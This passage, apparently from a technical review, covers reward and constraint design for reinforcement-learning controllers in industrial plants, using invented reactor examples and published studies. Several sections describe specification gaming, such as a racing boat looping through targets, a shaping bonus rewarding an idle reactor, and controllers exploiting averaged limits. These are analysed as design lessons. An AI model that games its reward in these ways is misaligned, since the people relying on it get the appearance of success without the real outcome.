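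In a plant, the true goal and the error in measuring it are usually related. In the invented reactor, the error is exactly the wear that measured profit omits. This wear is greatest where measured profit is highest, and full optimisation reduces true profit to its minimum of zero. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law, and it occurs here without any randomness. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that measured performance may often have no long tail while the true goal has one on its bad side, though they warn that their theorems, which assume independence, would not then apply. Rare, very expensive failures such as a burst reactor tube would produce this kind of tail, and a few years of normal operating data may include none.

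## Choosing which revenues and costs enter the reward

Once a designer knows which omissions could do harm, the next job is to write down a number that the controller can maximise. Each item enters that number as a quantity multiplied by a price, so leaving an item out has the same effect as pricing it at zero. For a plant, the reward for one step might be

product value − feed − energy − chemicals − disposal − wear − emissions + change in the value of stocks.

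The controllers described below use only some of these terms. All of them ran in simulation, though one battery study replayed historical market data.

### From the accounts to the reward

A product is worth its full price only if it meets the customer's specification, and in a batch process nobody knows whether it does until the batch is finished. *Reinforcement Learning for Batch Optimization* (2021), an abstract by engineers at the chemical company Dow, defines the reward as the profit margin, subject to process and safety constraints. *Control of A Polyol Process Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhu, Rendall and colleagues, uses batch time as a proxy for profit. The controller sets two feed rates and the temperature in a simulated polyol reactor. Once the batch meets four end conditions, which cover quality, safety and leftover feed, the reward is a constant divided by the time taken.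 The total feed is capped, so a shorter batch should mean more batches a year.

Within the plant's existing input limits, the controller arrived at nearly the same recipe as an earlier optimisation and the plant's own records. When Zhu and colleagues raised the upper limits, the controller finished the reaction 18% sooner, mainly by feeding faster. The reward doesn't include the cost of extra cooling or strain on the equipment, so the shorter reaction time doesn't by itself show that profit would rise. The time saved is also worth little if the company can't sell the extra product.

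Many industrial electricity tariffs charge for the highest demand in the month as well as for the energy used. Suppose a controller moves production into cheap hours, saves $0.03 on each kilowatt-hour it shifts, and draws an extra 2,000 kilowatts for four hours on 22 days. It saves about $5,300 on energy. If this raises the monthly peak by 2,000 kilowatts at $10 each, the demand charge rises by $20,000. A reward built only from hourly prices includes the saving but omits the added charge.

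Plants are also billed for chemicals and waste disposal. *Optimal control towards sustainable wastewater treatment plants based on multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) itemises the running costs of a simulated plant modelled on one in Jiangsu, China. The controller sets the oxygen level in a treatment tank and the dose of a chemical that removes phosphorus. The cost is the sum of electricity at 0.8 yuan (CNY) per kilowatt-hour, chemicals, transport, landfill at 0.52 CNY per kilogram of sludge, and a fixed 0.3 CNY per cubic metre of wastewater for items such as labour and maintenance, minus a credit for energy from biogas. Because the maintenance charge is fixed, the cost does not rise if the controller wears out the air blowers faster.

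Even a careful list of costs can contain a large error. Chen and colleagues give a sludge transport price of 0.005 CNY per kilogram per kilometre and an average distance of 200 kilometres, which makes 1 CNY per kilogram, almost twice the landfill charge. Yet transport accounts for only about 0.1% of their reported costs and landfill for about 10%. Leaving out the distance gives almost exactly the reported transport share. Either the stated price is wrong or the controller learned from a sludge cost about a third of the right size. The final cost per cubic metre does not look unusual enough to reveal the problem.

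### The value of what remains at the end

Training usually takes place in *episodes*, runs of fixed length after which the simulation restarts. Anything the controller has used up by the end of an episode is free unless the reward includes its value.

In this invented example, a plant trains its controller in one-week episodes. A new catalyst costs $300,000. Steady running uses 1% of the catalyst's life in a week, while harder running uses 5% and earns an extra $8,000. The controller can also put off buying $20,000 of feed by emptying the feed tank.

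| | Steady running | Running down |
|---|---|---|
| Cash margin for the week | $100,000 | $128,000 |
| Value of catalyst life used | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Feed used and not replaced | $0 | $20,000 |
| Margin after both | $97,000 | $93,000 |

A controller that maximises the cash margin earns 28% more by draining the tank and wearing out the catalyst, but this leaves the plant $4,000 worse off. More training does not help, because every episode starts with a full tank and fresh catalyst, whereas the real plant would start its second week with an empty tank.

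The usual correction adds an end value to the discounted return:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T + γᵀV(s_T)

where T is the number of steps and V(s_T) estimates what the plant can still earn from its final state. For stocks, it is often simpler to charge for feed when the controller uses it, whenever the company happens to buy it. Longer episodes help as well, but they only postpone the problem to the last few weeks. An engineer can look for it by plotting stocks and equipment condition through a test episode. If both fall sharply near the end, the end value is probably missing or too low.

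An end value can also be too high. If feed costs $400 a tonne and the reward values leftover feed at $500, the controller earns $100 for every tonne it buys and leaves in the tank.

Van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues (2026), in *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning*, measured how much a short horizon reduces revenue in a simulated tomato greenhouse. The reward is the value of fruit growth less the cost of heating, carbon dioxide and lighting. Over 25 test days, a predictive controller with a one-hour horizon earned average daily revenue of €0.063 per square metre, against €0.222 for a reinforcement learning controller. The learned controller acted every five minutes with a discount factor of 0.995, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200 steps, or about 16 hours. Van Laatum and colleagues suspect that the one-hour controller drew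 the greenhouse screens to save costs and avoid penalties, which kept light from the plants. The loose numerical tolerances they set for that controller may also explain some of its poor performance.

They then built a combined controller, which also plans one hour ahead but must end each plan near the state the learned policy would reach. It is penalised for any deviation from that state, and it uses the learned policy's action whenever that scores better. This controller matched the €0.222. The study is weaker evidence for the end value itself, because removing the end cost or the end constraint made little difference in a one-day test. Most of the benefit came from the option of using the learned policy's action.

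Sixteen hours is still short for a crop whose fruit takes 40 to 60 days to develop. The simulations lasted one day and training counted nothing after that, so a policy that left the plants in poor condition at midnight would have lost no reward.

A reward can reasonably leave out the cost of battery wear over a few days, but not for a policy that will run for ten years. *Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (2014) treats wear as negligible over a few days. To account for it over longer periods, the paper proposes an artificial allowance of charge and discharge cycles, with a discount on sales revenue that grows as the allowance runs out.

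### Rewarding an intermediate step

If the real payoff is rare, a controller may learn very slowly, so designers often add rewards for progress. The controller may then collect these rewards indefinitely and never finish the job. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes two well-known cases. A boat in a racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle through the same targets without completing the lap. A simulated bicycle rewarded for moving closer to its goal learned to ride around it.

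The paper's example has three states, which translate easily to a batch reactor. Cleaning and charging the reactor takes 20 hours on average. The plant then holds the batch at reaction temperature for an hour, which costs $50 in heat, and unloads it over the next hour, which earns $2,000. Repeating this cycle without pause earns (2,000 − 50)/22, or about $89 an hour.

An engineer who wants faster learning adds a bonus of $150 for each hour at reaction temperature. Production now scores (2,000 − 50 + 150)/22, or about $95 an hour. Holding the reactor at temperature without unloading it scores $100 an hour, so the best policy under this reward makes no product and loses $50 an hour.

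Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for their three states. They take a proxy that mixes the true reward r with V*, the future reward that a state leads to under the best policy:

(1 − β)r + βV*.

For any fixed β above zero, maximising this proxy produces the worst possible result once the final payoff is large and rare enough. The same problem is expected, but not proved, wherever valuable states are hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in, as in many batch processes.

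A safer bonus rewards a change of state. The engineer can add $150 when the reactor reaches temperature and subtract it when the reactor leaves that state. Holding the temperature then earns nothing extra, and the two entries cancel over a whole batch. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that bonuses of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ measures how far along a state is, leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Crediting changes in stock works the same way, whereas an hourly payment for holding stock gives the controller an incentive to hoard it. The polyol reward avoids the loop differently. Every step scores below zero until the batch meets its end conditions, so delay always lowers the total reward.

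### Rewards that omit the service

A plant that provides a service, such as cooling, may have no sales revenue to put in the reward. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulated cooling plant in which the reward depends only on power:

r = 1/(W/1000 + 1)

where W is the power in kilowatts. In the simplest task, the controller chooses how many chillers to run and no temperature limit applies. The best answer is zero chillers, and when the choice was between zero and one, all three learning algorithms found it within about 100 training steps. The researchers, mostly from the AI company DeepMind, designed this as a warm-up exercise, so it isn't an accident. But the same answer awaits any designer who enters the cost of a service and forgets its value.

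They then ended the episode whenever the controller chose zero or three chillers, and added a limit on the temperature of the chilled water. The best choice became one or two chillers, depending on the weather, but only one of the three algorithms learned to make that choice.

The formula can also reward power swings that use more electricity, including in plants with a temperature limit. Steady running at 1,000 kilowatts scores 0.5 per step. Alternating between zero and 3,000 kilowatts scores an average of 0.625 but uses 50% more energy. The curve is steepest near zero, so hours of very low power more than make up for hours of very high power. If the building can coast for an hour without cooling, the controller can score higher by swinging between extremes. A reward equal to the negative of the electricity cost would not have this effect.

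Poor growing conditions, such as very humid air, encourage crop disease, but the greenhouse simulation does not link disease to yield, so the revenue in the reward would not reflect these losses. Van Laatum and colleagues therefore add penalties when humidity rises above 90% or when temperature or carbon dioxide leaves a set range. With their weights, an hour at 95% humidity lowers the reward by as much as a loss of €0.042 per square metre would, which is nearly the combined controller's average daily heating bill. They chose the weights to make the penalties similar in size to profits, which is sensible for training but does not estimate how much fruit is lost to disease.

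### Fatigue in a wind farm

A turbine that directly faces the wind captures the most power, but it leaves slower, more turbulent air behind it. Turning the turbine slightly can steer this wake away from the turbines downstream, which may gain more power than the first one loses. *WFCRL* (Bizon Monroc, Bušić and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of simulated wind farms for testing learned controllers, cites estimates that wakes reduce the output of large offshore farms by 10% to 20%. Wakes also raise fatigue loads on downstream turbines by 5% to 15%.

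Since steering changes those loads, a reward for power alone could shorten the blades' life. Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues tested this in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), using three simulated turbines in a row. The power term in their reward is the farm's average output divided by the average under a conventional controller, minus one. The load term uses the *damage-equivalent load* for bending at the blade roots, which is a steady repeated load that would cause the same fatigue as the real, varying one. A neural network estimates this load during training.

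The reward falls when the highest load on any turbine exceeds the conventional controller's highest load by more than a set cap. Åstrand and colleagues trained versions with caps of 10%, 20% and 30%, and one with no load term.

All four versions produced more power than the conventional controller in a test with turbulence not used in training. Without the load term, load rose on the second turbine and fell on the front one. Caps of 20% and 30% limited the increase. Looser caps generally went with more power, except that the 10% version produced more than the 20% version. However, the 10% version's load hovered around its cap and at times exceeded it. In training, it had also kept incurring penalties long after the other versions had stopped.

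The 10% controller exceeded its cap, so this result doesn't show that a tight cap loses no power. The order of the two may also be due to chance, since Åstrand and colleagues tested only one set of controllers for each cap in a single 50-minute simulation. The better-supported finding is that adding the load term changed how the controllers steered and reduced the extra load, with some loss of power.

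Below the cap, extra load doesn't reduce the reward, so the reward gives the 30% controller no incentive to keep the increase to 5% rather than 29%. Engineers often assume that fatigue damage in glass-fibre blades grows with roughly the tenth power of the load. On that assumption, a 10% increase uses up blade life 2.6 times as fast, and a 30% increase nearly 14 times as fast. The simulated wind blew straight along the row, which would happen only part of the time on a real farm, but the caps still allow more damage than their percentages suggest.

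The term also compares only the highest loads. If the conventional controller puts loads of 100 and 60 on two turbines, a learned controller could raise the 60 to 109 and stay within a 10% cap. The term also covers only one kind of load, and does not penalise strain on the tower or wear on the motors that turn the turbine.

### Cost and environmental impact in wastewater treatment

Chen and colleagues trained one controller on the itemised running cost described earlier and another on a *life-cycle* reward, which combines energy use, greenhouse gases and nutrient pollution, including the effects of making and transporting the chemicals. Both had to meet the same discharge standard. The table gives results per cubic metre over ten simulated days and includes a plant on fixed settings for comparison. Nutrient pollution is in grams of phosphate equivalent and greenhouse gases in kilograms of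 carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Controller | Cost (CNY) | Energy (kWh) | Nutrients (g) | Greenhouse gases (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 0.939 | 0.576 | 3.4 | 2.527 |
| Life-cycle reward | 0.890 | 0.530 | 3.5 | 2.491 |
| Cost reward | 0.873 | 0.507 | 3.6 | 2.477 |
| Life-cycle reward, stricter discharge limit | 1.213 | 0.795 | 2.9 | 2.714 |

The cost-based controller did better than the life-cycle controller on cost, energy and greenhouse gases, and worse only on nutrients, although the abstract describes it as sacrificing environmental benefits. Electricity and chemicals both cost money and cause emissions, so a controller that economises on them reduces emissions without a separate emissions term in the reward.

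Over the ten days, the life-cycle controller kept about 2 kilograms more phosphate equivalent out of the water than the cost controller, but it spent 354 CNY more and emitted 290 kilograms more greenhouse gas. Someone who manages a fragile lake might well choose the life-cycle reward despite the extra emissions and a cost of roughly 177 CNY per kilogram of phosphate equivalent, but someone whose plant discharges into a large river might not.

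The cost reward favours low oxygen in the treatment tank because blowing air uses electricity. Too little oxygen can increase emissions of nitrous oxide, which the study counts as 298 times as potent as carbon dioxide. The reward has no term for nitrous oxide because the plant isn't charged for emitting it. In these simulations, the emissions avoided by using less energy and smaller amounts of chemicals outweighed this effect. A plant with cleaner electricity would save less carbon dioxide from the same cut in oxygen, so its total greenhouse gas emissions could rise.

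The last row of the table shows the effect of lowering the phosphorus limit from 0.5 to 0.3 milligrams per litre. Under the stricter limit, the controller used 160% more of the phosphorus-removing chemical than the fixed settings did. Over the ten days, it kept 10 kilograms more phosphate equivalent out of the water than those settings, but it used 4,388 more kilowatt-hours, cost 5,486 CNY more and emitted 3,730 kilograms more greenhouse gas. No choice of reward would have avoided these increases entirely, because the existing plant could meet the limit only with heavy use of chemicals and air. Chen and colleagues recommend upgrading the treatment process where such a strict standard applies.

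### Pricing battery wear

A battery that trades electricity charges when power is cheap and discharges when it is expensive, and each cycle uses up some of its life. Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, note that most earlier learned controllers for batteries left this cost out. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) gives a simple way to include it:

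wear cost = health lost / (1 − health at retirement) × replacement cost.

Suppose a battery costs $300,000 to replace and retires at 80% of its original capacity. If a cycle that sells one megawatt-hour reduces its health by 0.005 percentage points, the wear costs 0.00005/0.2 × 300,000 = $75. A controller whose reward omits wear accepts a price gap of $60 and records a $60 profit, while the owner loses $15. Adding a wear term makes the controller wait for a gap above $75.

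*Degradation-Aware Model Predictive Control for Battery Swapping Stations under Energy Arbitrage* (2025) suggests that a controller can reduce battery wear without losing much profit. The study simulated 180 days at stations that swap depleted batteries for charged ones and also trade electricity. A predictive controller with a simple wear model made about the same profit as a rule-based strategy, and its average wear cost was about 17% lower, though the wear was less even across the batteries.

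The form of the wear term also matters. Kwon and Zhu use a cost of αe^(βd) for a cycle of depth d, where d is the share of capacity that the cycle uses and α and β depend on the battery. A common shortcut charges every unit of energy the average wear cost per unit in past operation. If β is 4 and past cycles had a depth of 0.2, each of them cost 2.2α. A cycle of depth 0.8 moves four times as much energy, so the shortcut would charge 8.9α for it. The formula gives 24.5α, so the controller would make deep cycles that lose money.

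To assign the right cost to each step, the controller needs information about how deep the current battery cycle is. Kwon and Zhu therefore let it observe the last three points at which the battery switched between charging and discharging, which allows them to divide the cost of a whole cycle exactly among its steps. Adding a cost term can thus require adding observations, because without them the controller can't link the cost to the action that caused it.

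They also conclude that one deep cycle typically causes less wear than several shallow ones, but the inequality behind this leaves out β, and the formula can favour either deep or shallow cycling depending on β's value. If β is 1, a full cycle costs 2.7α and two half-depth cycles cost 3.3α. If β is 4, the full cycle costs 54.6α and the two half-depth cycles cost 14.8α.

Replacement cost may be the wrong price, because the owner might not replace the battery. Holtorf and Shin (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Degradation-aware Market Participation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, value the battery's remaining life by what it can still earn. Because a battery's health only declines, their method can start from a worn-out battery, which is worth nothing, and work backwards to estimate the battery's value at each level of health and charge. In operation, the controller weighs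 the revenue from each bid against the resulting loss in that value.

In tests on historical market data, this policy earned at least 10% more in total than the benchmark strategies, even after Holtorf and Shin tuned them. They argue that standard reinforcement learning would struggle here, because revenue arrives within minutes and the cost of wear appears over years. But the estimated value of a battery's remaining life depends on a forecast of future markets. They cite reports that annual revenues for two-hour batteries have fallen by nearly 50% in Texas, California and Britain. A controller that still valued battery life at the old revenues would be too cautious, saving capacity for opportunities that no longer exist.

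### Deciding how many terms to add

Including a cost at a rough price is often much better than leaving it out, provided the controller can't exploit the estimate behind that price. In the reactor from the previous section, a controller that prices wear at half or double its true cost still earns within about 6% of the best possible profit.

Some quantities in a reward have no agreed price. Chen and colleagues give energy, greenhouse gases and nutrient pollution weights of 0.38, 0.36 and 0.26, which they derived from a doctoral thesis. The thesis weighted the recovery of nutrients from sludge, and they applied that weight to nutrient pollution in the water. They also rescaled each quantity by its range in random trials, so one extreme energy reading in those trials would have made energy count for less. They acknowledge that weighting involves political, social and ethical values and that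 no best method exists. These choices are not visible in a single reward figure.

Models of the added costs may also be incomplete. The wastewater simulation leaves out greenhouse gases from the settling tanks and the harm that the phosphorus-removing chemical does to the microbes. The second omission matters under the stricter discharge limit, where the controller used the most of that chemical. The real plant might need even more of it or fail to meet the limit.

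More terms also make training harder. In the cooling plant, two of the three algorithms failed once temperature and equipment limits applied, and the wind-farm controller with the tightest cap never fully learned to stay within it. Each new weight must also be tuned, and in the greenhouse study the penalty weights strongly affected performance. When a controller with eight terms behaves badly, it takes longer to find which term is responsible, especially if the plant records only their sum.

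It therefore makes sense to start with the costs that the controller can change substantially and compete with profit, and to record each separately. For a disputed price, the designer can retrain the controller at half and at double the proposed value. If the setpoints barely move, the dispute can wait. If they move a lot, the people responsible for the plant need to choose the price or replace it with a limit they find easier to defend.

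## Setting and enforcing quality bounds

Setting a limit on purity or temperature saves the designer from pricing every grade of quality, but the limit still has to be enforced. Designers have four main ways to do this: subtract a penalty from the reward for each breach, cap the expected total of some measure of violation, require a batch to meet the limit with a set probability, or block actions that a model predicts will breach it. These methods provide different guarantees, so a controller that meets the requirements of one can fail those of another.

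### How large a penalty must be

Take the invented reactor again, with measured profit of 20x − x² at severity x and purity of 99.5 − 0.1x per cent. The customer requires 98.9 per cent, which the reactor meets up to severity 6. With a *penalty weight* of w per percentage point of shortfall, the reward above that severity is

20x − x² − w(0.1x − 0.6),

which is highest at x = 10 − w/20 for weights up to 80.

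| Penalty weight | Severity chosen | Shortfall in purity (points) | Profit | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.4 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.2 | 96 | 88 |
| 60 | 7 | 0.1 | 91 | 85 |
| 80 | 6 | 0 | 84 | 84 |

With a penalty weight of 40 per point, the controller breaches the purity bound by 0.2 points and scores 88, compared with 84 for staying within it. At the bound, profit rises by 8 and purity falls by 0.1 points per unit of severity, so the penalty deters a breach only if its weight is at least 8/0.1 = 80 per point.

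The necessary weight changes with prices, rising to 160 if every margin doubles. If margins double and the controller is retrained with the old weight of 80, it returns to severity 8. The plant then sells product below specification again, even though the bound and the penalty are unchanged.

The shape of the penalty also matters. A squared penalty is close to zero for a very small breach, so in this reactor no finite weight prevents every breach. A weight of 1,000 on the squared shortfall still leaves the product 0.036 points short. A flat penalty for any breach works here if it exceeds 16, the difference between the profits at severities 10 and 6. At 15, the controller raises severity all the way to 10, because the penalty doesn't grow with the size of the breach.

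Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, cite a proof that a penalty reproduces the original constrained problem if its weight exceeds the largest *Lagrange multiplier*. This multiplier is the amount of reward gained for each unit the limit is relaxed, and in the reactor it is 80. The designer rarely knows it in advance, and choosing a very large weight instead can make training unstable and reduce performance.

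Their own conditions remove the need for the multiplier in tasks that end at a goal, provided the system has no noise. The penalty for breaking a limit, which also ends the episode, must exceed the reward for reaching the goal, and the total weighted running cost must stay below that reward. For example, if the goal reward is 10 and a safe run uses at most 50 units of fuel, the penalty must exceed 10 and the weight on each unit of fuel must be below 0.2. A batch reactor with a clear end point could meet these conditions, but a plant that runs continuously has no final reward to set against the penalty.

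Bloor and colleagues tested a linear penalty in *PC-Gym* on a simulated reactor whose temperature had to stay between 321 and 327 kelvin. They trained two controllers to follow a concentration target, one with the penalty and one without. The reported probability of violation was 0.0727 without the penalty and 0.0003 with it. They define this probability as the share of episodes with any violation, but their plots cover 50 episodes, so a single bad episode would already give 0.02. The figure is probably a share of steps, because 50 episodes of 60 steps make 3,000 steps, and one bad step among them would give 0.0003. If so, one of the 50 episodes had a violation, and a customer who buys whole batches would see a failure rate of 2%.

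Singh, Stolte and colleagues at Shell met the pricing problem on a larger scale in *Real-time Optimization of Industrial Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They searched for the most productive settings of a simulated catalytic reactor system with 52 adjustable variables and 228 bounded outputs. To score each setting, they subtracted the total violation, scaled by fixed factors, from production. They describe the scheme as "not entirely foolproof" because some settings that broke constraints still scored highly, as severity 8 does in the invented reactor, so they discarded every solution with a violation. The best remaining solution produced 8.84 tonnes a day, against 9.35 for a conventional optimiser.

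In a second version, they squared the total violation and multiplied it by the training iteration number, so the penalty for a given breach grew as training went on. The median result over ten runs was 9.15 tonnes. This version also used a different learning algorithm, so the penalty may not explain the improvement. When the team tested the controller on catalyst conditions it had not seen in training, it left some of the permitted feed unused. They then divided the leftover feed among the reactors by hand, which raised median production from 9.04 to 9.18 tonnes.

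Discarding bad solutions was possible because the task was to find one set of operating conditions, but a controller that adjusts a running plant every minute acts before anyone can check the result.

### Running close to a threshold

Most penalties, like those for the wind-farm load caps, apply only once a limit is crossed. *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (Filipe, Bessa and colleagues, 2019) shows how a controller responds to this kind of penalty. The pumps at the station, in Portugal, use less energy when the tank is fuller. If the level rises above 7.2 metres, an alarm sounds and some of the incoming wastewater skips part of the treatment. The reward gives 3 points for each two-minute step with the level between 3 and 7.2 metres and subtracts 600 for each step outside that range. A second term penalises power use.

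In a test on 90 days of recorded inflow, with a statistical model in place of the real station, the controller kept the tank level at an average of 6.36 metres, compared with 6.05 under the existing rules. It kept the level close to the alarm threshold when inflow forecasts allowed.

| Controller | Alarms | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 1,671 | 379.8 |
| Learned, more weight on alarms | 4.55 | 369.7 |
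| Learned, more weight on energy | 38.7 | 316.5 |

With forecasts, the controller could lower the level before a surge arrived, so it could run near the threshold with far fewer alarms. Without them, it had about seven alarms and used 22% more energy than the existing rules. The higher level leaves less room for a storm that the forecast misses, and keeping that room does not increase the reward.

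The energy-weighted controller's higher alarm rate reflects imperfect training as well as the penalty for an alarm. Under the published reward, its 34 extra alarms lost it roughly 10,300 points, while its extra energy savings gained it only about 2,900, so it would have scored higher by behaving like the other learned controller. A designer therefore can't predict the number of breaches from the weights alone.

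### Capping an expected total

A *constrained Markov decision process* lets the designer state a limit instead of guessing a price. It has a reward r to maximise and one or more separate costs c, such as impurity or emissions. For one cost with a limit q, the problem is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]  subject to  E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ q,

where E is the expected value, γ is the discount factor, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t.

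The most common way to solve this brings the penalty weight back as a Lagrange multiplier λ, which the algorithm adjusts during training. It looks for the λ ≥ 0 that minimises, and the policy that maximises,

E[Σ γᵗ (r − λc)] + λq.

*SGPC* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The algorithm estimates future reward and future cost separately, improves the policy for the current multiplier, adjusts the multiplier and repeats. Rawat gives the adjustment as

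λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − q)),

where C is the estimated total cost under the current policy and η is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation" that rises while the policy is over its budget and can fall once the policy is safely below it.

In the reactor, let the cost be 98.9 minus the purity, with a limit of zero. With η at 100, the multiplier rises from 0 to 40, 60, 70 and 75 as it approaches 80, and the severity falls from 10 to 8, 7, 6.5 and 6.25. All five severities breach the bound. With η at 300, the multiplier jumps to 120, drops to 60 and rises to 90, while the severity swings from 10 to 4, 7 and 5.5.

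Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain these swings by comparing the standard update to the integral part of a PID controller, which responds only to accumulated error. They add the proportional and derivative parts, which damp the oscillation and reduce violations during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and treats the earlier updates as special cases. It was tested only in simulation. Even a well-damped update starts with too low a penalty on violations, so the early part of training doesn't belong on a real plant.

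Rawat explains that if some policy meets every limit with room to spare, the multiplier problem has the same best value as the original problem. The guarantees for learning algorithms are weaker. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), multiplier methods dominate this field when the algorithm has no model of its environment, but formal safety guarantees remain difficult. Methods that provide guarantees often rely on restrictive assumptions, such as a starting policy that already satisfies the constraints. That assumption is easier to meet in a plant than in most of robotics, because the baseline controller may already keep within the limits.

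The best policy may also have to choose some actions at random. In one of Rawat's examples, an operator has a fixed budget for replacing engines. The best non-random rule within that budget never replaces an engine and earns 3.45, while the best policy overall replaces a high-mileage engine with a probability of about 41% and earns 4.67. In a plant, a similar policy might decide at random which batches receive extra purification, which a quality manager may find hard to explain to a customer.

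### The carbon-constrained factory

Rawat tests the multiplier on a simulated factory with a carbon budget. Each day the factory makes up to three units, which sell for 10 each. A unit costs 2 to make and emits 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide with dirty energy, or costs 5 and emits 0.5 tonnes with clean energy. The budget is 30% of emissions under the most profitable unconstrained policy. The ± figures are standard errors over ten training runs.

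| Policy | Discounted profit | Discounted emissions (tonnes) | Average within budget of 31.35? | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution with the budget | 186.4 | 31.35 | Yes | 1.20 |
| Learned, no multiplier | 257.8 ± 3.2 | 99.08 ± 2.62 | No | none |
| Learned, with multiplier | 178.4 ± 4.0 | 28.44 ± 3.60 | Yes | 1.40 |

Rawat's table labels the emissions column "Cost", but the values are in tonnes. Adding the multiplier cut emissions by 71% and profit by 31%.

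Profit and emissions are both discounted by 5% a day, so a tonne emitted 50 days from now counts as 0.077 tonnes. The budget corresponds to steady emissions of about 1.57 tonnes a day, but a factory could also meet it by emitting little at first and much more later. A regulator who counts tonnes per year would need a different constraint.

The exact multiplier is 1.20 per tonne because clean energy costs 3 more per unit and saves 2.5 tonnes. At that carbon price the two kinds of energy cost the same, so a controller with a fixed penalty of 1.20 could choose either, and its emissions could be six times as high with one as with the other. Even the correct price can therefore fail to enforce a limit by itself. The exact solution meets the budget by mixing the two at random in one state.

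Emissions also varied widely between training runs. The average was 28.44 tonnes, with a standard error of 3.60 over ten runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. Since emissions can't be negative, results with this average and spread must include at least one controller that exceeded the budget of 31.35 tonnes, although the average is within it. A factory owner who trains a controller only once could therefore get one that exceeds the budget.

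### When the average passes and the batches fail

A constraint on expected impurity can hold even when many batches fail. If the limit is 1.0%, and half of all batches come out at 0.5% and half at 1.5%, the average is exactly 1.0% and meets the constraint, but half the batches are over the limit. In their tutorial, Bloor and colleagues call limits that hold only in expectation "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". The average is the right measure if the plant mixes all the batches in one tank before sale, but not if each batch goes to a different customer.

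A controller can also have a financial reason to make uneven batches. Suppose the reactor's margins are 50% above normal in half the hours and 50% below normal in the other half. Running steadily at severity 6 keeps every hour's purity at 98.9% and earns an average of 84. Running at 8 in the high-margin hours and 4 in the low-margin hours gives the same average purity and earns an average of 88, but purity falls short by 0.2 points in half the hours. Average catalyst wear, which the reward still omits, rises from 21.6 to 28.8, so true profit falls from 62.4 to 59.2.

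The multiplier that enforces this average is 60. To hold the bound in every hour, the penalty would have to be at least 120 in the good hours and 40 in the bad ones. *EigenSafe* (2025) notes that its safety multiplier should in theory vary with the state and action, but uses a single number, which grew large enough in training to enforce the constraints. In the reactor, a single penalty of 120 on shortfalls would similarly work in all hours.

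*Saute RL* (2022) compares methods on a simulated car that must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The safety costs it reports for episodes during training show how much an average can leave out.

| Method | Task score | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| Multiplier | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| Multiplier with PID update | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
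| Multiplier on the worst outcomes | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID version had a lower average safety cost than the plain multiplier, but its worst 1% of episodes were worse than those of the controller with no safety term. Sauté lets the controller observe the remaining safety budget, so it can become more careful as the budget runs out. This nearly eliminated the safety cost but lowered the task score by about 5%.

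The same issue arises in plants when a limit applies to an average over time. If a permit caps average emissions in each clock hour at 100 milligrams per cubic metre, a controller can emit at 20 for the first half of one hour, 180 for the next 60 minutes and 20 for the half hour after that. Both clock hours average 100, but the 60 minutes that straddle them average 180. Limiting the rolling hourly average prevents this, though it still allows short peaks. With either kind of average, the controller has to observe how much of the allowance it has already used, because that affects which actions are permitted next.

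The designer can instead count only shortfalls, so that a very pure batch can't offset a bad one. If the permitted total is zero, the multiplier can never fall, because the shortfall is never negative. Each chance breach in training raises the penalty for later ones, and the policy may become far too cautious. A small allowance above zero avoids this, but someone has to decide how much failure is acceptable.

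### Chance constraints and safety margins

A *chance constraint* sets the acceptable failure rate α directly, by requiring the plant to stay within its limits with a probability of at least 1 − α. An *individual* constraint applies this to one limit at one moment, and a *joint* constraint applies it to every limit throughout a batch. If a batch has 60 independent checks and each satisfies an individual constraint by passing with a probability of 99%, only about 55% of batches pass them all.

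*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) splits a joint constraint into individual ones that together guarantee it. With 60 checks and a permitted failure rate of 1% per batch, each check could have at most a 0.017% chance of failure. These individual limits are safe but often stricter than necessary, because failures tend to occur together.

The controller can meet such a constraint by aiming for a point inside the limit, a practice known in process control as back-off. Suppose the reactor's purity varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 0.05 points. If the controller aims exactly at the 98.9% limit, half the product fails. To pass 99% of the time, it must aim about 0.12 points higher, which lowers the severity to about 4.8 and measured profit from 84 to 73.

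In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) calculate the margins as part of training. Their simulated bioreactor grows cyanobacteria that make a blue pigment, and the controller sets the light and the inflow of nitrate. The nitrate concentration and the ratio of pigment to biomass both have upper limits, and the aim is for 99% of batches to stay within both throughout.

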